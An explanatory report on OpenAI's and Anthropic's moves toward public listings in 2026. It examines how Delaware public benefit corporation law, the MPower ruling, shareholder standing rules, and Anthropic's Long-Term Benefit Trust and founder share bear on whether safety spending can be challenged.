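# Public Listings and Mission Governance at OpenAI and Anthropic

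## The listing plans of January 2026 and what followed

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are American companies that develop large AI models. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and some of its former staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Each has a stated mission to make AI benefit humanity and a legal structure meant to put that mission ahead of shareholder returns. In January 2026 newspapers reported that both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, and its shares now trade on the Nasdaq. OpenAI has filed draft papers with the regulator and says it will probably list in 2027.

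### What a listing is and why the companies wanted one

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually gives its holder a claim on profits and a vote, used mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and has final authority over large decisions. The company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, sets its purpose, its kinds of shares and the votes that go with each. A charter can be changed, and Anthropic's has been. Using copies that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that the 2021 text committed the company to AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions have "the long term benefit of humanity" instead.

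A private company sells its shares to investors it chooses. In an initial public offering (IPO), or listing, it sells shares to the general public for the first time, and the shares then trade on a stock exchange. To hold an IPO in the United States, a company files a registration document, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share sales and company disclosure. Investors receive the part of the form called the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts, its risks and who controls it. Investment banks, called underwriters, help set the price and find buyers.

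The main attraction of going public for both companies was money. *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (Reuters, 2025) cites people familiar with OpenAI's thinking, who said a listing would let the company raise capital more efficiently and use stock to make bigger acquisitions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a livestream that week that going public was "the most likely path for us, given the capital needs that we'll have".

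Those needs come mostly from computing. Training and running large models takes data centres full of specialised chips, and developers commit to them years before the revenue arrives. Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, put OpenAI's reported commitments at $1.4 trillion of data-centre spending by 2033. The company had raised about $64 billion from investors by then. HSBC projected that OpenAI would be $207 billion short by 2030, even with revenue of as much as $213 billion. Anthropic's obligations looked modest in late 2025, when the most prominent figure was a $30 billion commitment to buy Microsoft's cloud services. They had grown to roughly $900 billion by the time it listed, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus. About $70.7 billion of that falls due within twelve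 months of 30 September 2026.

The other reason concerns staff, since employees of a private company often hold shares they cannot easily sell. Nolan pointed out that few people would leave just before they could sell their shares. The effect partly reverses afterwards, because later recruits get stock options whose value depends on the share price.

In exchange, the company gets shareholders it did not pick, who can sell whenever they like. It must also publish quarterly results and disclose its finances and business risks in far more detail than a private company does.

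### The two structures, briefly

Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs). These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the business affects, and a public benefit named in the charter.

OpenAI runs its business through OpenAI Group PBC. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints that company's whole board. After a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation also held 26% of the stock and a warrant for more shares if the company reached certain milestones.

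At Anthropic, the additional layer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT, or the Trust), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its power comes from a special class of shares (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The Trust now elects four of the seven directors. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) described it as "an independent body designed to help Anthropic achieve its public benefit mission". The listing added a single share that gives the founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

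### What the newspapers reported

The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI might list, perhaps as early as 2027. On 30 October 2025, Reuters then reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was considering filing in the second half of 2026, had looked at raising at least $60 billion, and might be worth up to $1 trillion. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had told associates that the company was aiming for a 2027 listing, while some advisers expected late 2026. A spokesperson said an IPO was "not our focus", and in November Friar said a listing was not in the company's near-term plans.

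On 2 December, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare for a listing that could come as early as 2026, according to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic explores IPO plans as it contends OpenAI*. Anthropic had talked informally with large investment banks but was still far from choosing underwriters. The report didn't give the size of the offering, but it mentioned a private funding round, then under negotiation, that could value the company above $300 billion. A spokesperson told Reuters that Anthropic had not decided whether or when to go public.

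On 29 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported an earlier date for OpenAI's listing, the fourth quarter of 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first* summarizes the report. OpenAI was in informal talks with banks and had hired a chief accounting officer, Ajmere Dale, and an investor relations executive, Cynthia Gaylor. It was also trying to raise more than $100 billion privately, at a valuation of $830 billion. OpenAI's executives worried that Anthropic would list first, and Anthropic had told its own financial partners that it was open to listing by the end of the year. Anthropic expected to break even in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team* also attributes the timing to the market for new listings, which was reopening after a slow spell.

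Nolan guessed that whichever developer listed first might attract most of the waiting demand, especially from small investors, because there were few ways to buy shares in a company that did nothing but AI. The sums were also large enough to crowd the market. Hammond, in *SpaceX, OpenAI, and Anthropic could all go public in 2026*, reported for the Financial Times that the three listings would together raise more than the roughly 200 American IPOs of 2025 had. By 24 February, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Mega IPO Redraws 2026 Road Map for Listing Hopefuls* (2026) was reporting without qualification that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps toward going public that year.

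Nearly all of this came from unnamed sources, and the dates shifted as a result. The hiring is firmer evidence, because a company has little need for a head of investor relations until it expects to have many investors. OpenAI has since returned to the date that Friar gave privately in October 2025.

### What commentators asked between January and March

Most of the coverage was about whether investors would tolerate the losses. The companies' missions usually got a sentence or two, and a reader interested in safety has to search through the revenue reporting to find the questions they would want answered.

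In February 2026, Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, asked in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* whether OpenAI's structure could protect safety even before a listing. OpenAI's tax filing for 2022 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 omitted both "safely" and the clause about financial return. Ebrahim argued that it would be hard to hold the boards of the Foundation and the company to a commitment to safety that neither organization's mission mentions. It would be harder still because all but one of the directors sat on both boards and would be overseeing themselves. On this view, a listing would add to the pressure to make money for shareholders.

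Ebrahim took the Foundation's 26% stake to mean that it had given up nearly three-quarters of its control. That inference is weak because, according to the same article, the Foundation appoints every member of the company's board, and that right does not shrink with its shareholding. The worry about overlapping directors remains and, if anything, matters more, because control lies in the power to appoint directors.

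On 5 February, Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) presented the listings as a test of whether the developers' ambitions could survive public scrutiny. It called Anthropic's stance on safety both its strongest selling point and its biggest constraint. The pressure it described came not from shareholders but from customers who wanted fewer limits, and from a dispute with the US government over surveillance and autonomous weapons that put a Pentagon contract at risk. Investing.com's guide *Anthropic IPO* did discuss shareholders, remarking in general terms that public investors examine governance closely when a company openly weighs shareholder value against other aims.

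Nolan wrote that shareholders would want quarterly results, which "could potentially complicate" OpenAI's mission of developing safe and beneficial AI. Nolan does not explain how. The usual argument is that a delay for safety testing, or a cautious product decision, reduces revenue that quarter, while any benefit comes later or never appears in the accounts. Altman had said on a podcast in December that he was not excited about running a public company.

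It is unclear how much a listing would add to the commercial pressure that already existed. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said, "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible." Amodei was talking about competition and sustaining tenfold annual revenue growth. Anthropic was then a private company that had just raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. Anyone who argues that public shareholders will shorten a developer's horizon has to show what they add to the pressure from private backers and rivals.

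Nolan listed disclosure among the risks of going public because OpenAI would have to reveal more about its spending, and perhaps more about the dangers of its products, while it faced lawsuits over psychological harm that its chatbot had allegedly caused. Axios also expected the companies to have to disclose their risks. Both considered disclosure from the company's or the investor's point of view. Disclosure also benefits outsiders who want to know what a developer believes about its own models, at least if the company describes the risks candidly.

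Nolan, Axios and Ebrahim did not ask whether a shareholder could sue over money spent on safety. Market Memo's *Breaking down Anthropic’s ownership*, an undated newsletter from about that time, comes closest to addressing the question. It says that a listed Anthropic would still be legally obliged to balance profit against its mission, and that the Trust would go on electing directors. Market Memo also expected that no shareholder would have a majority. That may be right about ownership, but Market Memo did not anticipate the founders' majority of the general vote.

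### From the filings to the first day of trading

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, giving it "the option to go public" after the SEC finished its review. A confidential filing lets the SEC start its review before the public can see the company's accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) noted that Anthropic had raised $65 billion the week before at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's for the first time. The next day Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

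OpenAI announced its own confidential filing on 8 June. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company said in a statement quoted in Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent*. It had not settled on a listing date and said it might be a while, because some of what it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company.

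Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* on 29 June that OpenAI was weighing a delay to its listing. On 19 August, Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview on 11 September, citing safety, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). Stan (2026) objected in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* that the 2027 date was already months old and that other reasons had previously been given for it.

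Anthropic went ahead with its listing and publicly filed its Form S-1 on 26 October, to list its Class A common stock on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT (Anthropic, 2026). Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley distributed the prospectus, though the previous December Anthropic had been far from choosing underwriters. The shares were offered at $83 and began trading on 19 November. The base offering came to about $81 billion, well above the $60 billion that OpenAI had tentatively set as a minimum a year earlier. Zinner also reports a private sale of $26 billion to seven technology companies, most of them Anthropic's suppliers. Including that sale and the underwriters' option on extra shares, the total was nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. The stock closed at $88.91 on 20 November.

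OpenAI has kept 2027 as its likely listing year but has not committed to it. Its president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that the company would be ready to list in 2027. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, reported that it was also raising around $30 billion privately, partly in case the listing was delayed. Its financial figures have since worsened. Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*, cited press reports that annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, and that the company was on course to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 rather than the planned $25 billion. On 8 December, Brockman said that OpenAI would go public when it judged the moment right, and that 2027 was the most likely year.

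## What a public benefit corporation's directors owe, and who can hold them to it

The early coverage left open whether a shareholder could sue a developer for spending money on safety. The answer depends mostly on Delaware law, because both companies are incorporated there. Delaware created the public benefit corporation on 1 August 2013 (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, 2020). The current rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, in the subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*. They allow directors to spend a great deal on safety but require hardly any such spending.

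### The duty in the statute

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, which can be any positive effect, or any reduction in a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. No official checks whether the benefit is ambitious or even measurable. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its public benefit as the "responsible development" and upkeep of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

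Section 365(a) requires the board to run the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit in the charter. It doesn't rank the three, set a minimum weight for any of them, or define "balance". A board can therefore give shareholders nearly everything or very little and still call the result a balance.

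Section 365(b) gives directors a nearly free choice in how they strike the balance. A director's decision about the balance satisfies the fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty, if it passes three tests. The director must be informed and must be disinterested, meaning free of a personal stake that could distort the choice. The decision must also not be one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test that only indefensible decisions fail.

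Directors can show that they are disinterested more easily than the term suggests. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not alone give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary company. A founder with billions of dollars in shares can therefore vote to release a model early, gain from the rise in the share price, and still count as disinterested.

The penalties are also mild. Delaware companies may include a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026) explains that, under section 365(c), a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest. With such a clause in place, a shareholder who won would usually get an order to stop or redo the decision,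 but no money. The statute lets a charter provide otherwise, so a company could choose to make its directors liable for damages if they neglect the mission.

People outside the company have no claim under the balancing duty. The board must weigh the interests of people the company affects, but under section 365(b) that requirement creates no duty to them. If criminals used an AI model to attack a city's water system, the city might sue the developer for negligence or under some other law, but it could not sue the directors for giving its residents' interests too little weight.

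Section 366 requires a PBC to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must cover the board's objectives for promoting the benefit, the standards it has adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, and no auditor has to check the result. Outsiders may not see the statement, because the company doesn't have to publish it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

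Anthropic does more than this minimum. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is public, will appear annually, and closes with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Some of the evidence in the foreword is useful work people have done with Claude, such as finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. This evidence is relevant to whether Anthropic benefits humanity, but it doesn't show shareholders how the board traded safety against revenue in any particular decision. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts who spoke to the Associated Press made the related complaint that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

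### Ordinary companies, B Corps and nonprofits

Directors of an ordinary company traditionally have a fiduciary duty to maximize stockholder value, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). Judges rarely enforce this duty against everyday decisions. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that informed and disinterested directors acted in good faith for the company's benefit, and they don't ask whether the decision was wise. An ordinary software company can therefore spend heavily on testing if its board believes that accidents would cost more.

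The presumption has a limit, which lawyers usually illustrate with *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court. Craigslist, the classified-ads site, charged for very few of its listings. Its two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, wanted to preserve that culture even after their deaths. eBay owned about 28% of the company. To keep eBay from ever taking over, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that dilutes the holding of anyone who buys too many shares. The court struck the plan down because the directors of a for-profit company could not use such a device to defend a culture they openly placed above shareholders' returns. But it did not order Craigslist to start charging for ads.

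This case is probably the best argument for the PBC form at a company like Anthropic. Newmark and Buckmaster held a majority of the votes but still lost to a minority shareholder, because their reason for resisting was not valid under ordinary corporate law. Founders who control a PBC can openly give that kind of reason.

A board has even less freedom when it sells control of the company. *Revlon*, a 1986 case about the cosmetics maker, requires a board selling control to seek the best price reasonably available to stockholders, as Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) summarizes it. Judges also examine the sale process more closely than they would an everyday decision.

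People often confuse PBCs with B Corps. A B Corp is a company that has passed an assessment of its social and environmental performance by B Lab, a private nonprofit, and it can lose the label if it stops meeting B Lab's standards. A company becomes a PBC by including the required language in its charter, without any assessment. Section 366 allows a PBC's charter or bylaws to require third-party certification, but certification is optional.

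A PBC also differs from a nonprofit in that it has shareholders and can pay them all of its profits. A nonprofit has no shareholders and must use its surplus for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general can enforce that requirement. At OpenAI, the Foundation is the nonprofit and OpenAI Group is the PBC. Section 363 bars a nonprofit without stock from merging with a PBC, so such a nonprofit can't merge directly into its own PBC subsidiary.

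### The first ruling on a sale of control

No court decided whether and how the *Revlon* rule applies to a PBC until 29 July 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). The dispute concerned a deal that changed control of MPower, a PBC that lends to students.

According to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*, MPower's board had handed the decision on the deal to a special committee of independent directors, who hired their own lawyers and financial advisers. Holders of more than half of the stock objected and demanded a vote, but the committee approved the deal without one. Holders of about 30% then sued the committee for breach of fiduciary duty and two lenders for aiding the breach. They alleged that the committee had passed up alternatives that would have made shareholders more money.

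The court held that a PBC's directors can't have a duty to maximize the price, because section 365(a) tells them to balance the price against other things. It then applied the three tests of section 365(b), found that the plaintiffs had alleged nothing to show that the directors failed any of them, and dismissed the case for good. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, the firm that advised Anthropic on its listing, also concluded that the directors had no duty to maximize the price in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). They added that the court had left open whether judges should still examine such sales more closely than other decisions, but had suggested that this committee's process would have survived a closer look.

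The protection also covered the lenders. Gibson Dunn, another law firm, points out that section 365(b) treats the directors' duty as satisfied, so there was no breach that anyone else could have assisted. By the same logic, a supplier or a bidder could press an AI developer to set aside its mission without being liable for assisting a breach, as long as the directors met the section's tests.

Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* calls section 365(b) a "statutory business judgment rule" and reads the decision as freeing PBC directors from any single duty to maximize value, in a sale or at any other time. That seems right as a reading of the statute, but the case is weaker evidence of how a court would treat a safety dispute. The plaintiffs attacked only the price, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary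 Duties* (2026) notes, and did not challenge how the committee had balanced the other interests. The court therefore did not have to decide how much weight a mission must get or what counts as a failure to balance. It also said that it would almost certainly have dismissed the claim against the committee under section 144, a separate protection that isn't limited to PBCs.

Law firms' advice to boards after the ruling is mostly about process. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*, Wachtell Lipton warned that choosing the form is "not a free pass" and advised directors to identify clearly the interests they are weighing. Akerman recommends recording the balancing of interests in board minutes. A board that follows this advice will have a good defence whichever way it decides.

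### Does the form protect safety spending from shareholders?

The argument that it does runs roughly like this:

1. Directors of an ordinary company must put shareholder value first, so shareholders can challenge safety spending that lowers profit.
2. Directors of a PBC may give up profit for the sake of the benefit in the charter.
3. Safety spending serves that benefit.
4. Courts will not overturn such a choice if the directors were informed and disinterested.
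5. Shareholders therefore can't use the courts to stop a PBC from spending on safety.

The business judgment rule already protects nearly all safety spending at ordinary companies, because a board can almost always say that a disaster would hurt shareholders more than the precaution does. The PBC form starts to matter when the board can't honestly say that. For example, an AI developer might hold back a model because of a small chance of a catastrophe. The victims would mostly be strangers, and the damage would far exceed the company's assets. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so their share value wouldn't reflect most of the harm. A PBC's board could openly justify holding back the model to protect the public, whereas an ordinary board would have to describe the choice as good for long-term value.

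Anthropic may have been less frank with investors in its filing than that legal freedom allows. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as it can.

The claim that a PBC's directors may trade profit for the public benefit looks secure. It follows from section 365(a), and the MPower ruling confirms it for the hardest situation, a sale of control.

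Whether safety spending serves the public benefit depends on how the charter describes that benefit. Anthropic's wording includes "responsible", which plainly covers safety testing. But "the long-term benefit of humanity" also covers cures for diseases and economic growth, and a board could cite those as reasons to release a model sooner. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) page lists five goals, two of which concern safety. The other three are for AI to strengthen democracy and global stability, expand prosperity, and bring benefits that everyone shares. Under the democracy heading, the company writes that "Democracies hold the lead in AI", which a developer can easily use to argue for speed. A board that shortened its safety tests to stay ahead of a less careful rival could sincerely claim to be serving its public benefit. The company can also amend the wording, as it did after 2021.

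The premise about the courts has the best support, since it rests on the text of section 365(b) and now on a ruling. But that text protects a board whether it spends a billion dollars on safety or considers spending the money and decides against it.

A shareholder who sues a PBC over its safety spending will probably lose. This doesn't mean the company has to put safety first, though people often want to draw that conclusion.

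The statute requires the board to consider safety spending, but outside a few cases it leaves the decision to the board. A board that approved a release without learning that its own staff had found a dangerous capability would have trouble showing that it was informed, and would lose the protection of section 365(b). A director with a separate financial interest in the release, such as a large stake in a customer waiting for the model, would also lose that protection. So would directors who made a decision so reckless that no sensible person would approve it. Releasing a model without safeguards after the company's own tests had shown that it could help an amateur build a biological weapon might be one such decision. Even if a court found a breach, it would be more likely to send the decision back to the directors than to set a safety budget for them.

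Anthropic seems to have recognized early that the legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit would not be enough by itself. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted a structure that would give its directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to strike that balance when the stakes were highest.

### A board delays a profitable model by six weeks

Suppose a listed PBC has a model ready to sell, but its safety staff ask for six more weeks of tests and the board agrees. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, the delay would cost a company with that revenue about $780 million in sales. Some of those sales would just come later, but some customers might switch to a competitor for good.

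If a shareholder sued, claiming that the directors gave too little weight to profit, the judge would ask whether the directors had informed themselves, for instance by reading the test results and an estimate of the lost sales. The judge would also ask whether any of them had a personal reason to want the delay, and whether a person of sound judgment could have approved it. On these facts the suit would fail. It would very likely fail against an ordinary company too, because the delay's $780 million cost is less than 0.05% of the roughly $1.75 trillion Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading, and a botched release could cost far more. For a delay of this size, PBC status adds little except that the directors can be open about their reasons.

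If the staff asked for six weeks and the board instead read the same documents and released the model anyway, a shareholder who cares about safety might sue. The judge would ask the same questions, and this suit would fail too. The result would change only if something went wrong in how the board made its decision, for example if the chief executive had kept the staff's request from the other directors.

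Section 365(b) refers only to directors, but executives may set a release date without a board vote. An executive who ordered a delay would have to rely on the ordinary business judgment rule or ask the board to approve it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, says investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after a missed revenue target.

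Anthropic's directors may weigh humanity against profit as they see fit, but the company still has to meet the terms of its contracts. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the exhibits to the filing show that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a delay made Anthropic miss such a target, the directors' balancing duty would not oblige Google to pay. Lenders and suppliers can therefore put pressure on a safety decision that shareholders could not challenge.

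### A bidder offers far more than the market price

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain the PBC form to the Associated Press. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square, he said, refusing would have breached their fiduciary duties because the offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. "This is the situation that the public benefit charter is trying to avoid," he said.

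The comparison is good, but it makes the law for ordinary companies sound a little stricter than it is. *Revlon* applies once a board has decided to sell control, and a board that hasn't may turn down a bid it believes is too low. In 2011 the Court of Chancery let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, keep their poison pill for that reason. But an ordinary board can't comfortably refuse an offer that its own advisers consider generous just because it distrusts the buyer. Twitter's directors, by contrast, accepted Musk's offer and sued to make the sale go through when he tried to withdraw.

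An AI developer whose shares trade at $83 might receive an offer of $124.50, a 50% premium, from a rival with a poor safety record. To refuse, an ordinary company's directors would have to argue that the shares were worth more or that another plan would do better for shareholders. A PBC's directors may refuse because they expect the rival to shut down the safety team, and they may accept $110 from a more careful buyer instead. After the MPower ruling, shareholders who sued over the difference would have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or irrational.

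But the directors may also take the $124.50. Section 365(b) protects them equally if they have considered what the rival would do with the models. In the MPower case, the public benefit form's first big success in court, the section protected directors who had approved a change of control against the wishes of the holders of most of the stock. The form therefore may not keep an AI company out of careless hands.

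At Anthropic, a hostile bidder would face more direct obstacles than the balancing duty. The Trust elects most of the board, and the founders' single share outvotes all the Class A stock, so someone who bought every share on the market would still not control the company. Rijo also reports a 12% cap on the stake of Amazon, one of the few companies rich enough to bid. The balancing duty would matter if a shareholder later sued, arguing, as eBay did, that the people in control had put their own ideals above minority shareholders' financial interests.

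### Dropping the status

A buyer who acquired a whole PBC could turn it into an ordinary company. So could its existing owners, and doing so has become easier than it used to be. Under the act that the Delaware General Assembly passed in 2013, a PBC needed the votes of two-thirds of its stock to become an ordinary company. The act also gave appraisal rights to shareholders who opposed their company's conversion into a PBC, meaning that they could ask a court to set a fair value for their shares and make the company pay it. These conditions were in section 363, which still had the heading "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights" in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017).

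The legislature removed all this in 2020, and section 363 now deals only with mergers involving nonprofits. Some guides still describe the old rules, including a handbook on the Association of American Law Schools website (AALS, 2021), which has an appendix on when section 363 requires a two-thirds vote. The general rule for charter amendments now applies, so the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

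The difference matters because Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. Under the old rule, they would have needed other shareholders with about another 16.6% of the vote to drop PBC status. Under the general rule, they need no other shareholders, but the board must propose the amendment. Public shareholders who would prefer an ordinary company therefore can't start the process, and they couldn't win the vote if the founders opposed them.

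A board that proposed to give up PBC status would still owe the balancing duty in making that decision. Section 365(b) would also protect it, so a shareholder who wanted to keep the mission would have to show that the directors had failed one of the three tests. The PBC form therefore works better as a defence for people who already want to keep the mission than as a restraint on people who don't, and that restraint has to come from whoever appoints the directors and whoever holds the votes.

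### Who can sue

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and only if they own enough stock. A derivative suit is one that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. In an ordinary company, the statute sets no minimum holding for such a suit, according to Open Casebook, a free law textbook, but Section 367 sets one for PBCs. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. In 2017 the section's heading was "Derivative suits", but the section now covers any action to enforce the balance, so a shareholder can't avoid the minimum by suing in their own name.

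For a listed company worth more than $100 million, $2 million is always the lower figure. At the offer price of $83, it comes to about 24,100 Anthropic shares, and at the closing price on 20 November to about 22,500. The listing made an enormous difference:

| Company | Value of the whole company | Smallest holding that can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic while private, May 2026 | $965 billion | 2%, about $19.3 billion |
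| Anthropic after its first day of trading | $1.75 trillion | $2 million (2% would be $35 billion) |
| OpenAI while private, at the valuation it sought in January 2026 | $830 billion | 2%, about $16.6 billion |

Before the listing, only Anthropic's largest backers, or a group of them acting together, could have brought such a suit, and they also had less public ways to complain. Now a medium-sized pension fund can bring one, and so can 241 people with a hundred shares each. The threshold is based on shares, not votes, so the founders' voting majority doesn't prevent a suit. If OpenAI listed OpenAI Group in its present form, the same change would take effect there on the day of the listing.

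More people can sue, whether to defend profit or the mission. A hedge fund might allege that the board gave too little weight to profit. In the takeover example, a shareholder with the minimum holding would lose about $1 million when the board rejected the bid, enough to justify consulting a lawyer. Safety-minded shareholders might allege that the board neglected the mission, but they would gain no money by winning, and where the charter shields directors from damages, their lawyers could not expect a share of a large payout. Suits for profit therefore seem more likely than suits for the mission, even though the statute treats them alike.

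Besides meeting the threshold, the plaintiff in a derivative suit must generally have owned shares at the time of the decision, so someone who first bought Anthropic stock on 19 November can't bring one over a safety decision from the summer. The plaintiff must also ask the board to sue or explain why asking would be pointless, for example because most of the directors would face a real prospect of being held liable. Section 365(b) makes that prospect remote. None of these limits apply to suits over misleading statements to investors, which follow federal law.

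Delaware allows a corporation's charter to require that disputes about directors' duties be brought only in Delaware courts, but doesn't allow it to prohibit bringing them there. So even if Anthropic's charter had an arbitration clause, the clause could not keep a suit over the balancing duty out of the Court of Chancery, where a judge decides cases without a jury.

Inspecting the company's records costs less than suing and may prove more useful. Akerman notes that the court in the MPower case repeatedly faulted the plaintiffs for not obtaining those records first. Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect board minutes and similar documents, however small their holding. Investigating suspected wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the shareholder has some credible evidence of it. Minutes showing that the directors approved a release without first discussing a worrying safety test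 would be about the best evidence a plaintiff could get that the decision was uninformed. If the directors did discuss it properly, the minutes would probably defeat the case.

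## Who controls Anthropic now that its shares trade

Because the balancing duty leaves directors so much freedom, what Anthropic does about safety depends largely on who picks its directors. The Trust elects four of the seven with the single Class T share. The seven co-founders hold the single Class F share through a company they own together, the Founder LLC, and use it to decide who gets the other three seats. People who bought stock on the Nasdaq can also vote on those three seats, but they can't fill one against the founders' wishes.

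### The Trust before the listing

Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, with places for five trustees, to make directors answer to someone besides shareholders. It is legally a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, the trustees look after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust instead serves an aim, in this case the public benefit in Anthropic's charter. The Class T stock it holds pays no dividends and is useful only for electing and removing directors.

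The Trust gained that power in stages. Anthropic's outside lawyers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the Trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic also has to warn the Trust before taking certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, says these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Presumably the warning gives the Trust time to act through the directors it elects.

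Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When the Trust appointed the security expert Richard Fontaine, Anthropic said that trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic". So the company can give its views on who oversees it but can't vote on the appointments.

In the 2023 announcement, Anthropic also said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic kept the trust agreement private, so outsiders couldn't tell how large the supermajority had to be or whose shares counted. In 2024, when the Trust elected only one of five directors, the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that stockholders could overrule or end the Trust. One commenter argued that Google and Amazon must have more power than the Trust or the staff, since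 otherwise they wouldn't have invested. Another replied that people sometimes invest despite a real chance of losing everything if they expect a high enough return.

The reply seems right, but a better one was that Google and Amazon held non-voting stock, which would not have counted towards a supermajority. The worry about other stockholders remained. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an article in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, describes several thresholds in an earlier charter. One route required at least 85% of the general vote, excluding the Trust's own stock and all non-voting stock. The article notes that these terms are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public description and suggests that the description probably referred to the trust agreement instead.

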